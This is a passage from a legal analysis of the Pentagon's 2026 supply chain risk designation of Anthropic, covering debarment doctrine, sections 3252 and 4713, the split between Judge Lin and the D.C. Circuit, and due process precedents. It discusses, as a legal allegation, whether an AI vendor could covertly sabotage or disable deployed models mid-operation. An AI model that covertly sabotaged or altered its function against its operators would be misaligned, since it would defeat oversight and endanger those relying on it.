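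The D.C. Circuit applied the idea to contractors in *Old Dominion Dairy v. Secretary of Defense* (1980). Military purchasing officers had turned down a company that supplied dairy products to American bases overseas because an audit had raised doubts about its integrity. Nobody told the company about the accusation until it had lost the work. A finding that a bidder is not responsible ordinarily requires no hearing. But the court held that the government owed the company notice of the charge and a chance to answer before acting, because it had called the company dishonest and taken away business as a direct result. An informal exchange, such as a telephone call, would have been enough.

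Falling share prices and worried customers, which companies often cite, are not enough for a stigma-plus claim under *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010). General Electric objected that the Environmental Protection Agency could order it to clean up polluted sites before any hearing, and that such orders hurt its share price, brand and credit. The D.C. Circuit replied that these losses came from the market's reaction and that the government itself had taken nothing away. A company claiming stigma-plus must also show either that the government removed a benefit to which the company had a legal right, or that the stigma is so severe that it "broadly precludes" the company from its chosen line of business.

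That is in slight tension with Burger's list of nervous banks and falling shares. The two decisions are compatible, because in *Gonzalez* the government had already declared the traders ineligible and the market losses only showed how much that mattered. A frontier AI lab has mostly private customers, so it would struggle to show that losing federal work has shut it out of the AI business. Its better argument is that officials took away its eligibility to compete for contracts. Judge Lin had to consider this alongside the government's national security claim in ruling for Anthropic on due process.

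### Debarment in all but name

Agencies sometimes stop dealing with a company without sending it any notice. Courts call this de facto debarment, and treat it as unlawful because the agency excludes the company without following the procedures for debarment. The company has to prove that the agency has decided not to deal with it in future, using either a statement by officials or conduct that has no other sensible explanation, such as rejecting bid after bid for the same reason without ever examining it. Losing one contract proves very little, and losing several may only mean that the company's bids were poor.

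The General Services Administration stopped giving contracts to Art Metal, an office furniture manufacturer, without beginning debarment proceedings. The agency was in the middle of a corruption scandal, and the company had received a lot of bad publicity. In *Art-Metal-USA v. Solomon* (1978), the federal district court in Washington treated the freeze as a debarment without the required procedure and ruled for the company.

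Trifax, which supplied nurses and other medical staff, lost a similar claim against the city government of Washington in 2003. An inspector general had criticised the company in a report, and Trifax said officials had shut it out of contracts as a result. The D.C. Circuit agreed that formal debarment takes away a liberty the Constitution protects, and that a severe enough stigma can do the same without a formal order. But Trifax kept winning government contracts after the report. A company that has recently won a few government contracts will find it hard to persuade a judge that anyone has blacklisted it.

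The two cases differ mostly in the evidence available, which favours careful officials. An agency may never face a serious challenge if it quietly buys from a competitor each time and records a plausible reason in each file. But an official who announces that the government will never deal with a company again has supplied the proof himself. The posts of 27 February presented the break with Anthropic as permanent, which made them unusually useful evidence for the company.

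### Declining to buy and declaring unfit

Together, the cases require more procedure as the government moves from choosing a product to judging a supplier. The Pentagon needs almost no procedure when it picks another model for its price, performance or licence terms. If it rejects a bid because it thinks the bidder is dishonest, *Old Dominion* requires it to tell the company so and consider its response. If it bars the company from all contracts, it needs a recognised ground, evidence and a decision that responds to what the company said, and the bar should have an end date.

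Some decisions are hard to classify as either a judgment about a product or an accusation of misconduct. A buyer may honestly distrust a supplier because of how it behaved in negotiations, and that distrust is partly about the product, since the buyer will depend on the supplier to maintain it. The government can fairly say that it should not have to treat such distrust as an accusation. This is harder to defend when the government applies its judgment to other people's purchases. A Pentagon official who doubts Anthropic's reliability can act on the doubt by not renewing a contract. An official who tells every contractor to remove Anthropic from its defence work also communicates that doubt to the whole market, and the company has much more to lose if the official is wrong.

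Four technology trade associations made this point in the D.C. Circuit case. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) described the dispute as one over commercial contract terms and argued that the Pentagon had effectively debarred Anthropic without the required process. The associations wrote that the procurement system Congress built "protects no one" if an agency can turn such a dispute into a supply chain finding and disregard the safeguards.

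The FAR partly supports the government. Its debarment rules, in subpart 9.4, do not cover orders under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which are addressed in a separate part of the regulation. Congress created that separate process for suppliers that may have broken no rule but are still dangerous to rely on, such as a firm that a hostile foreign government could order to tamper with its software. A company facing such an order cannot simply demand the steps in subpart 9.4 and has to look to the supply chain statutes for protection.

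## What limits do the supply chain statutes set, and do they bind?

The supply chain statutes let officials exclude a company without debarring it, but Congress attached conditions. Each statute defines the danger that justifies an exclusion and requires officials to consult colleagues, put certain findings in writing and inform Congress. Hegseth relied on both statutes in March and gave nearly the same explanation under each. The section 4713 notice quoted in Anthropic's petition to the D.C. Circuit follows the section 3252 letter almost word for word, replacing "covered systems" with "covered procurements". Judge Lin found that Hegseth had violated most of section 3252's conditions, but the D.C. Circuit found no breach of section 4713 that could help Anthropic.

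### The two texts

In 2010, Congress passed the provision that became section 3252. A Senate report from the time, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, warned that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had exposed the Pentagon's networks to attack. The Pentagon buys equipment with parts from many countries, and a hostile government could tamper with a part before the Pentagon receives it. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The 2018 Act that contains section 4713 gave agency heads across the government a similar power and defined the danger more broadly.

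| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To protect the Pentagon's national security systems from attack through suppliers | To keep agencies from using information technology that endangers national security |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
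| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation |
| Who must advise | Procurement or other relevant officials; Pentagon rules add a joint recommendation based on a risk assessment by the intelligence under secretary | The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer, in a joint recommendation |
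| Written findings | The exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk | The same, plus the class of purchases it covers |
| "Less intrusive measures" | A written finding that none is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | None required in advance | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision |
| Notice to Congress | Yes, including which milder measures the department considered and why they would not do | Yes, including the basis for the decision |
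| Urgency exception | None, as there is no advance notice to delay | The agency head may delay notice if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Scope of exclusion | Technology for national security systems, from contractors or subcontractors | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Route to court | An ordinary suit in a federal district court | A petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |

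The only reported earlier use of these powers was in September 2025, when the government issued an order under the 2018 Act against Acronis, a Swiss data protection company. There may have been others, since section 3252 lets officials limit what they disclose. Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

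Section 3252 gives the supplier very little procedure. Judge Lin thought this was because Congress had foreign saboteurs in mind, who generally have no due process rights and would be unlikely to appear and argue their case. Congress relied instead on checks inside the government. Other officials must review the case before the Secretary acts, and congressional committees must receive an account of what he considered. If officials treat those checks as a formality, little else in the statute protects the supplier.

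Neither statute lets the Pentagon control contractors' private business. Section 3252 does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally while working for the department. Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic therefore had no legal basis, and the government conceded this in the California case. Its lawyers asked Judge Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he plainly lacked the power to order it. She refused. The ban was still in place, and the department could enforce it by quietly declining to hire companies that ignored it.

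### Open refusal and covert sabotage

Michael wrote in the memorandum behind the designation that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" through its contract terms, and that this met section 3252's definition of supply chain risk. Judge Lin disagreed, reading the definition as aimed at covert acts or hacks, not at positions a company takes openly in a negotiation. The Senate report supported her reading, because it described suppliers who slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems.

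In court, the government made a better argument than the one in the memorandum. It said that Anthropic's hostility in the press and its questions about one military operation raised a risk that the company would resort to sabotage if it did not get its way. Section 3252 does cover a *risk* that somebody *may* commit sabotage, and saboteurs seldom announce their plans, so a Secretary who had to wait for proof would often act too late. Judge Lin did not require proof, but she wanted some reason to suspect this company in particular of covert sabotage, and she found none. Many defence suppliers could hide an unwanted function in a software update, and Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

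Judge Lin also reasoned that if distrust were enough to make a supplier an adversary, as the government's reading implied, a Secretary could designate any company he found too stubborn or too arrogant. The requirement that a designation be "necessary" would then restrict nothing, and technology companies would lose the ordinary protections against debarment. But she did not limit "adversary" to foreigners, so an American company that gave officials real grounds to fear sabotage could still meet the definition.

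### The steps the Pentagon skipped

Even if a supplier met the definition, the Pentagon would have to follow the steps required by the statute and by its own rules. Judge Lin found that it had failed to take several of them.

The most important problem concerned less intrusive measures. Hegseth's determination repeated the statutory phrase that none was reasonably available, but no document in the record discussed any. Michael later swore that the department had considered such measures but did not say which ones. Hegseth sent identical letters to six congressional committees without the discussion of alternatives that section 3252 requires. Judge Lin therefore treated the finding as missing. The requirement to inform Congress makes this kind of shortcut easier to detect, because officials who have weighed the alternatives can send the committees their notes.

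To Judge Lin, an obvious alternative was for the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic and remove Claude from its systems with the company's help. The government replied that this would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, whose model might sit inside another company's product. Judge Lin answered that Michael's memorandum had never mentioned the problem, and that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict risky subcontractors. Her second answer is weaker because the subcontract limit she cited, from the debarment rules, would have covered Anthropic only if an agency had used the debarment procedure against it. The Pentagon might have had a decent case that milder measures left a gap, but nobody wrote it down before Hegseth signed.

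The risk assessment also came from the wrong official. Pentagon rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over supply chain assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025. Judge Lin noted that the department had not amended its rules, and that Michael did not claim the intelligence under secretary was unavailable. The rule matters in practice because an intelligence official with no part in the negotiation could have considered whether the company was dangerous or just difficult to deal with.

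The government argued that all these errors were harmless. It said there was no doubt about Hegseth's "commitment to his course of action", which might suggest that better paperwork would have changed nothing. Judge Lin replied that his commitment rested on the information he had, and that he might have changed his mind with a fuller picture. She also declined to guess what Congress would have done with a proper explanation. Besides the Ninth Circuit's strict test, she quoted the D.C. Circuit's own 2003 decision in *Sprint v. FCC*, which held that a complete failure to follow a required procedure is not harmless if there is any uncertainty about its effect.

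### "What Anthropic does, not why"

The D.C. Circuit started from different statutory language. Anthropic argued in its request for an emergency stay that section 4713 was meant for hostile states and other bad actors, not for an American company with no ties to them. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the statute requires no bad motive. He gave two of its verbs their plain dictionary meanings, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account by a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court. To "manipulate" is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" is "to decline to grant or allow".

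With those meanings, the definition fits Anthropic quite easily. The company is a "person" and shapes Claude's design through training. The D.C. Circuit's opinion gives examples, such as preventing the model from helping to make biological or chemical weapons and training it to follow a written constitution. As a result, Claude declines some user requests. Katsas accepted that Anthropic did this "with noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes him.

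Section 4713 is about manipulating a product, but the two prohibitions in dispute existed only in a contract, and a contract clause does not alter software. Anthropic also pointed out that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in the models the Pentagon was already using. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not go on using AI systems "trapped in amber". His reasoning therefore depends on Anthropic being able to build its contractual limits into the next model, and on the Pentagon eventually needing that model.

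The statute's text gives the majority real support. In 2010 Congress wrote "an adversary", but in 2018 it wrote "any person". It also put "maliciously" before one item in the list, introducing unwanted functions, but not before "manipulate". A lawyer can fairly argue that Congress knew how to require malice and chose not to require it for every verb. There is also a practical reason to ignore motive, since a commander whose system refuses an order in the middle of an operation has the same problem whether the supplier acted from malice or conscience.

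The majority's reading is too broad. Suppose Larkfield Systems, the invented firm with the spare-parts program, sells a version that stops working when the customer's licence runs out. On the majority's definitions, Larkfield has manipulated the program so as to deny its function, because it has skilfully arranged for the program not to do something the customer wants. Most commercial software has limits of some kind, so few suppliers would fall outside the definition. Any real restriction would then have to come from the rest of the statute, which requires the agency head to find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough.

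The majority reviewed the finding about milder measures leniently. At the hearing in May, Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, said that a department that distrusted the model could simply stop doing business with the company. Sharon Swingle, for the government, replied that the Pentagon had chosen the designation because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas similarly accepted that once Hegseth had identified the risk, he could make a "clean break" and avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor.

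That is a sensible reason for a broad exclusion. The statute allows one only if milder measures are not *reasonably* available, and a measure that takes a year of audits may not be. But that reason explains only why the Pentagon rejected a case-by-case review, not why it could not have stopped its own purchases and told contractors to keep Claude out of the most sensitive systems. A total exclusion is nearly always simpler than a partial one, so if simplicity is enough to meet the condition, officials can nearly always meet it.

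### Urgency after the fact

Section 4713, unlike section 3252, gives a company a right to notice and a chance to respond before the agency head decides. The agency head can delay this only if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, and must then give notice as soon as practicable. Hegseth used this exception. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company heard about the determination only after he had signed it, and did not receive the document itself until 19 March.

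Anthropic argued that there was no real urgency. It could point to Hegseth's own post, in which he kept Claude in military service for up to six months. Urgency and a six-month phase-out can be consistent, since a department may want to stop becoming more dependent on a supplier at once and still need time to replace what it has. But Hegseth had set the 27 February deadline three days beforehand, and he could have sent a notice with it so that Anthropic could begin preparing its answer.

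The majority did not have to decide whether the claim of urgency met the statute, because it held that any error was harmless. The department sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider. Katsas wrote that a company that had "already mounted a failed challenge" could no longer show harm from not being heard earlier. The court also rejected Anthropic's constitutional complaint about the timing.

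This makes the advance notice requirement hard to enforce. An agency head can claim urgency, exclude the company, then hear its arguments and confirm his own decision, and the later hearing excuses the lack of an earlier one. The company's best chance is to get a court order before the agency finishes reconsidering, which Anthropic tried and failed to do. The majority's approach has some justification, since sending the matter back so that Hegseth could hear arguments he had already read would probably have produced the same exclusion a few weeks later. But it harms later companies, whose arguments might have persuaded an official who had not yet committed himself.

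### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson thought the majority had misread the definition. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Similarly, a park sign that bans "cars, motorcycles and other vehicles" probably does not ban a child's tricycle, although a tricycle is literally a vehicle. Henderson concluded from the neighbouring words and the legislative history that Congress was dealing with "nefarious actors", and that the statute covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means" (as quoted by CCIA).

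Henderson wrote that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. On this reading, Anthropic posed no supply chain risk because it had done nothing deceptive. Krumins and Ligon reverse her position in their case summary, writing that she argued Anthropic did fall within the definition.

She also objected that the majority's reading left officials nothing to assess. A statute about risk normally requires them to judge how likely a harm is. But if a supplier "manipulates" a product just by enforcing limits that the department finds unreasonable, any supplier willing and able to enforce such limits presents "not only a risk but a certainty". She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

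Her reading also has a drawback: a supplier could openly build a refusal into software that the military depends on, and the Pentagon could not use section 4713 against it, however dangerous the refusal was. The Pentagon would have to rely on its ordinary powers, which let it stop buying the product but make it harder to remove the product from other contractors' work. Henderson would presumably answer that Congress can write a statute for that problem if it wants one. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with her on method. He criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to other threats, though he accepts that such statements do not settle what a law means.

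### Different words or different judges?

The majority presented the two rulings as compatible. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because its definition is narrower, and that they did not control a case under the broader law. On that view, Congress gave the Pentagon a narrower power and a broader one, and Hegseth's reasons fell within only the broader one.

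The wording does explain a good deal. Part of Judge Lin's analysis was about whether a supplier becomes an adversary by arguing over terms, a question that doesn't arise under section 4713, which refers to "any person". The difference also changed what the government had to argue. Under section 3252, it had to predict that a company that had negotiated openly for months would turn to secret sabotage. Under section 4713, as the majority read it, the government only had to point to what Anthropic was already doing openly.

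But the definitions share most of their words, including "sabotage", "maliciously", "surveil" and "disrupt". Judge Lin read section 3252 as describing covert acts, and Henderson read section 4713 in much the same way, even though it includes "any person" and "manipulate". The broader wording therefore allowed a ruling for the government but did not require one. The D.C. Circuit panel divided over how far the specific words in a list should limit the general one at the end.

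The finding about less intrusive measures is a better test, because both statutes word that condition identically. Both courts also considered the same Secretary and the same explanation by Michael. Judge Lin wanted evidence that somebody had weighed an alternative before Hegseth signed, while the D.C. Circuit majority accepted a reason that made sense of his choice. The records differed slightly, since the D.C. Circuit was also reviewing his refusal in June to reconsider. Even so, the disagreement comes from how much the judges expected a Secretary to show for a finding about national security, not from the statutory language.

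The rulings on harmless error are harder to compare because the errors were different. In Judge Lin's case, nobody had done the analysis, the wrong official had made the assessment, and the department had not fixed either problem. In the D.C. Circuit's case, the notice came late. A judge could consistently excuse the late notice and still reject the missing analysis. The two courts still seem to differ in attitude. Judge Lin gave the company the benefit of the doubt about what a proper process might have changed, while the D.C. Circuit majority took Hegseth's later refusal to show that it would not have changed the result.

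### What a future Secretary can do

Under Judge Lin's ruling, a Secretary can still use section 3252 against a supplier if he has a concrete reason to fear covert tampering, such as a foreign government's control over its engineers, but not because the supplier refuses a contract term. The Pentagon could easily avoid several of the defects she found. It can change its own rule about the intelligence under secretary, and staff can write a few pages for Congress about alternatives. Her reading of the definition is the most important limit, because better paperwork would not make an open disagreement count as sabotage by an adversary. But she is a district judge, so judges elsewhere do not have to follow her reading, and the Ninth Circuit has yet to rule on the government's appeal against her earlier injunction.

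The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves a Secretary much freer to exclude an American company that openly restricts what its product will do. He can exclude it immediately from the department's own contracts and from subcontracts for the department's work, and hear the company afterwards. Heads of civilian agencies have the same power over their own purchases. Congress requires every challenge to a section 4713 exclusion to be filed in the D.C. Circuit, so no other appeals court can adopt Henderson's reading. Only the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress can change the rule.

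Some limits remain. A supplier meets the definition only if it is doing something to a product or is able to, so a company that merely criticises the Pentagon does not qualify. Katsas's reasoning relied on the steady arrival of new versions, so it would be harder to apply to a company that sells a finished program and never updates it. The agency head must still connect the restriction to national security in writing, and cannot extend it to contractors' private dealings.

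The two rulings together protect an AI company less than Judge Lin's ruling would alone. A Secretary who finds section 3252 too narrow can use section 4713, which nominally requires more notice but covers more conduct and technology.

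## Does a claim of national security remove the right to be heard?

A company that the supply chain statutes don't protect can still rely on the Fifth Amendment. Since 2001 the federal appeals courts have mostly held that national security can limit what the government must disclose and, in an emergency, let it act before hearing from the affected party. But officials have to show that there is an emergency. The D.C. Circuit applied that rule in favour of a Chinese sensor manufacturer in August 2026. Five weeks later, it let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic and hear the company afterwards.

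### The balancing test

To decide how much procedure the government owes someone, courts use a test from a dispute over disability benefits. In 1972 a state agency that assessed claims for the Social Security Administration wrote to George Eldridge that he no longer appeared to be disabled. The letter gave reasons and invited him to send more information. He wrote back to disagree, but the government stopped his payments. He could have had a full hearing later, with back pay if he won, but he argued that the government had to hold the hearing before it stopped his payments.

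The Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) after weighing three factors: his interest, the risk of a mistake that more procedure would prevent, and the burden on the government. His interest was serious, though disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on being poor. Medical reports settled most cases, so live testimony would correct few mistakes, and hearings for every recipient would be expensive. Eldridge still received the reasons and a chance to answer them in writing before he lost a payment, although lawyers often cite the case to show how little due process can require.

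A national security concern strengthens the government's case for limiting the right to be heard. But the risk of a mistake can also be higher in national security cases, because officials often rely on secret reports that nobody outside the government can check.

### Terrorism lists and a wind farm

Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, based the D.C. Circuit's August ruling mainly on two older cases about Iranian opposition groups. In 1999 the State Department renewed its listing of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran as a foreign terrorist organisation and treated the National Council of Resistance of Iran as another name for the same group. The listing froze their money in American banks and made it a crime to give them material support. The groups had no chance to see or answer the evidence beforehand.

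In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the government argued that it could delay the hearing because the decision concerned national security and relied on sensitive information. The D.C. Circuit said these reasons might justify keeping classified material secret but did not by themselves justify a delay. Once the Secretary of State had tentatively decided to list a group, she had to notify it, give it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, at least in writing. She could postpone these steps only by showing a "particularized need" to do so. The court left the listing in force while the department corrected the procedure. The department then let the groups respond, kept them on the list and won when they sued again.

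The People's Mojahedin asked the State Department in 2008 to remove it from the list, saying it had given up violence. This time it could submit its own evidence, but it did not see the unclassified part of the department's file until after the Secretary had refused. In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State* (2010), the D.C. Circuit found that inadequate because a group cannot rebut material it has not seen. The court again left the listing in force. The department took so long to reconsider that in 2012 the court gave it four months to decide, and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton removed the group that September. The group's supporters had also run a long political campaign, so it is hard to know how much the right to reply contributed.

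The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Lin, considered the same problem in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2012). The Treasury had frozen the assets of a charity in Oregon in February 2004 and listed it as a supporter of terrorism in September. The charity had to guess the reasons for the investigation, and guessed partly wrong. The court accepted that the Treasury could freeze the money without warning, since a group that knows a freeze is coming can move its funds abroad. But it held that the Treasury should then have given proper reasons and reduced the effect of secrecy, for instance by summarising the classified evidence or showing it to a lawyer with a security clearance. The charity stayed on the list because the court treated the violation as harmless. It was confident that a better procedure would not have changed the result, partly because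 of the charity's ties to its Saudi parent organisation.

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) concerned a business deal, which makes it closer to Anthropic's case. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four small companies developing wind farms in Oregon, near airspace where the Navy trains. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them on the advice of CFIUS, a federal committee that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. He acted under the Defense Production Act, the statute that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. Ralls had made a presentation to the committee and answered its questions, but it never learned what evidence the government had. The D.C. Circuit held that the government owed Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, even though the final decision belonged to the President. The two sides settled in 2015, and Ralls agreed to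 sell the wind farm companies.

The four cases gave targets a fairly clear right to be heard, but using it rarely changed the outcome. They also show that the government can justify holding the hearing after it acts if it has evidence that a warning would let the target move assets out of reach. The owner of a bank account could transfer the money within minutes of a warning, a risk that doesn't arise with a wind farm.

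### A sensor maker on the Pentagon's list

Congress requires the Secretary of Defense to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes these as companies that knowingly receive help from the Chinese government and contribute to China's defence industry. The Pentagon may not buy from a listed company, and the departments of Homeland Security and Energy may not give it various contracts, grants and loans. The statute does not require the Secretary to warn a company before listing it.

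Hesai, a Chinese company, makes sensors that measure distance with light, mostly for driver-assistance systems and self-driving vehicles. The Pentagon put it on the list in January 2024, and Hesai sued in May. That October the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one, with additional grounds and evidence that Hesai saw only afterwards. A district judge ruled for the government. He did not decide whether Hesai should have had a hearing, because he thought the lack of one had made no difference.

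The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling on 18 August 2026. Under the stigma-plus test, the government did not dispute that the label hurt Hesai's reputation, but argued that Hesai had lost nothing concrete because it could not name a contract or grant that it wanted and could no longer get. Garcia answered that Hesai had lost the right to be considered, whether or not it had a particular contract in mind. He pointed out that the Supreme Court had not asked Norma Grace Constantineau whether she planned to buy alcohol during her year-long ban. He left open how the test would apply to a company that had disavowed interest in government work, or whose business had little to do with it.

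A company's choice of argument can decide whether its due process claim succeeds. DJI, a Chinese drone manufacturer, challenged its place on the same list, and the D.C. Circuit rejected its due process claim four days before ruling for Hesai. DJI argued only that the stigma shut it out of its chosen business, which is much harder to prove than lost eligibility for contracts. DJI still won its case under arbitrary-and-capricious review.

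The government gave two reasons why Hesai should not have had a hearing before the listing. The first was the list's national security purpose, which the court had already rejected as a sufficient reason in 2001. The second was that a company with advance notice might hide its ties to the Chinese government, for example by moving assets into a new firm or concealing who owned it. That is a sensible worry about some companies, but the Pentagon had not explained how Hesai, whose shares trade publicly, would do it. Hesai had also been on the list for months, so a warning would have given it no new incentive to hide anything.

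Garcia contrasted this with a 1974 Supreme Court case about a yacht that officials had seized under a forfeiture law without first telling its owner, who could have sailed it away or sunk it if warned. The D.C. Circuit had also let the State Department close a Palestinian information office without an advance hearing, because foreign relations can change quickly. The court did not rule out a late hearing in national security cases, but it required officials to explain what would go wrong if they gave notice early.

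The government also said that Hesai had never identified the evidence it would have submitted, but the court did not require it to. Hesai had not seen the Pentagon's new material, so it could hardly have prepared an answer. Garcia took the same approach as the judges in the 2001 case, who had no reason to think the Iranian groups could have changed the Secretary's mind but refused to presume that a reply would have been useless.

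The court ruled for Hesai and sent the matter back to the Pentagon for a proper procedure, but it left the 2024 listing in place. In June 2026, before the ruling, the Pentagon had published a new list that again included Hesai, this time with reasons. The court held that the new list did not end the case, partly because the Pentagon might keep listing the company without hearing it first and "may already" have done so.

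### What a reply from Anthropic could have corrected

Nine days later, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Anthropic's due process claim, citing *Hesai* repeatedly. She began with what the company stood to lose. Hegseth had officially labelled it an adversary, and the measures took away its right to compete for federal work and to work with defence contractors. The government replied that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, because its revenue grew between April and June. Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction had blocked the measures by then. The government also noted that some agencies had been slow to comply, but Lin based her analysis on what the orders required agencies to do.

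The risk of a mistake mattered most in her analysis because the Pentagon had made a mistake. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party". But once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a version of the model, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It also cannot send updates as an ordinary software company does. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone can use it.

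Anthropic could have explained this in a letter of a page or two, but it learned of the memorandum only after it had sued. By the time of the August ruling, the government no longer defended the claim that Anthropic could reach deployed models. Hearing from Anthropic first would therefore have taken little effort and removed the main risk in the memorandum. The Pentagon could not cite secrecy as a reason not to do so, since it later filed the full administrative record on the court's public docket.

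Still, a reply might not have saved the company. When the government gave up its point about deployed models, it argued instead that Anthropic might introduce hidden flaws into a future version. If Anthropic had corrected the memorandum in February, Michael might have written a better one. The government could also argue that the company had some warning, because Hegseth threatened the designation to Amodei's face three days before the deadline. But he warned Anthropic about the penalty for refusing the contract term without telling it that the Pentagon believed the company could switch Claude off in the middle of a battle, which was the belief Anthropic needed to answer.

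Judge Lin accepted that a real and urgent threat would weigh heavily in the government's favor, but she found no urgency. The Pentagon had audited the Anthropic software it already used and did not claim to have found any tampering. The remaining worry was about future models, but the Pentagon decides when to install those, so it could have waited for Anthropic's reply before installing the next one.

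Her ruling does not require advance notice for every designation under section 3252. She thought many designations would be lawful without it, because the threat was immediate, the supplier was a foreign organisation without constitutional rights, or the supplier was hostile and had little federal business. Anthropic was an American company with a lot of government work. On those facts, she saw "no principled basis" for treating it worse than Hesai or the Iranian groups.

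### The case for a hearing afterwards

The government argued in both courts that a later hearing was enough. In California, it said Anthropic could ask the Pentagon to reconsider, challenge the designation under the APA or sue for breach of contract. This argument has some force, because courts have long let officials destroy rotten food or seize a yacht before hearing from the owner. A contractor also loses its eligibility for new contracts on the day an agency *proposes* to debar it. A Secretary who sincerely fears that a supplier might sabotage military software has at least as much reason to act quickly as an official who suspects a contractor of overbilling.

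But an ordinary contractor receives the specific charge with the notice, before the debarring official has made a final decision. The March designation gave Anthropic thirty days to appeal, but the two posts of 27 February offered no way to object within the government. A lawsuit is a weak substitute for replying to the Secretary, because a judge decides whether the designation was lawful, whereas the Secretary can drop a lawful designation if he learns that it is unwise.

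The D.C. Circuit accepted the government's argument under section 4713. Judge Katsas's opinion rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it "a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion". According to Bot Mutiny, the court held that the need to move quickly justified giving notice and a hearing after the exclusion. When the Pentagon reaffirmed the exclusion in June, Anthropic filed its second petition to make sure the court would review that decision too (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

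Speed is the kind of reason that can justify a late hearing under *Hesai*, which requires officials to show a specific need for one. The cases also differ, because Hesai's name was on a list, while Claude was running inside military systems and the United States was in an active military conflict. Krumins and Ligon note that the same three judges had stressed that conflict in April when they refused to pause the exclusion. Congress also included an exception for urgent cases in section 4713, but the 2001 ruling shows that following a statute does not by itself satisfy the Constitution.

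The distinction is still unpersuasive because it does not explain what Anthropic could have done with two weeks' notice. The company could not change the versions the Pentagon was already using. The majority answers that Anthropic would shape future versions. That makes the risk more plausible but weakens the claim of urgency, because a new version takes time to arrive and the Pentagon can decline to install it. Anthropic, like Hesai, also already knew that the Pentagon was considering action against it. Any motive to retaliate would already have come from Hegseth's threat on 24 February.

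The need for speed would better justify a smaller step. The Pentagon could have stopped installing new versions of Claude, told contractors to do the same on military systems, and given Anthropic ten days to respond before deciding on a lasting exclusion. This would have resembled the short suspension that Judge Burger was willing to allow in *Gonzalez*, and it would have protected the Pentagon against the danger the majority thought most serious.

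In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic says that the Secretary claimed urgency in "a single conclusory sentence", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that an American company with a good record now gets "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations". The comparison is fair about timing, since the court required the State Department to hear the Iranian groups before listing them. It is less fair about results, because those groups won their cases but stayed on the list for years, and Anthropic did eventually see and answer the unclassified reasons.

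One panel of the D.C. Circuit cannot overrule another, so *Hesai* remains good law there. The next company that the Pentagon excludes without warning will cite *Hesai*, and the government will cite the Anthropic ruling. The outcome will depend largely on how closely the judges examine the claim of urgency. If they accept a general reference to a conflict or to the importance of the technology, the exception will cover most of what the Pentagon buys for its weapons and networks.

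### Replying to an official who has already decided

After Hegseth had publicly called his decision final, Anthropic was supposed to persuade his department that he was wrong. Changing the decision would have required him to reverse himself in public and contradict the President.

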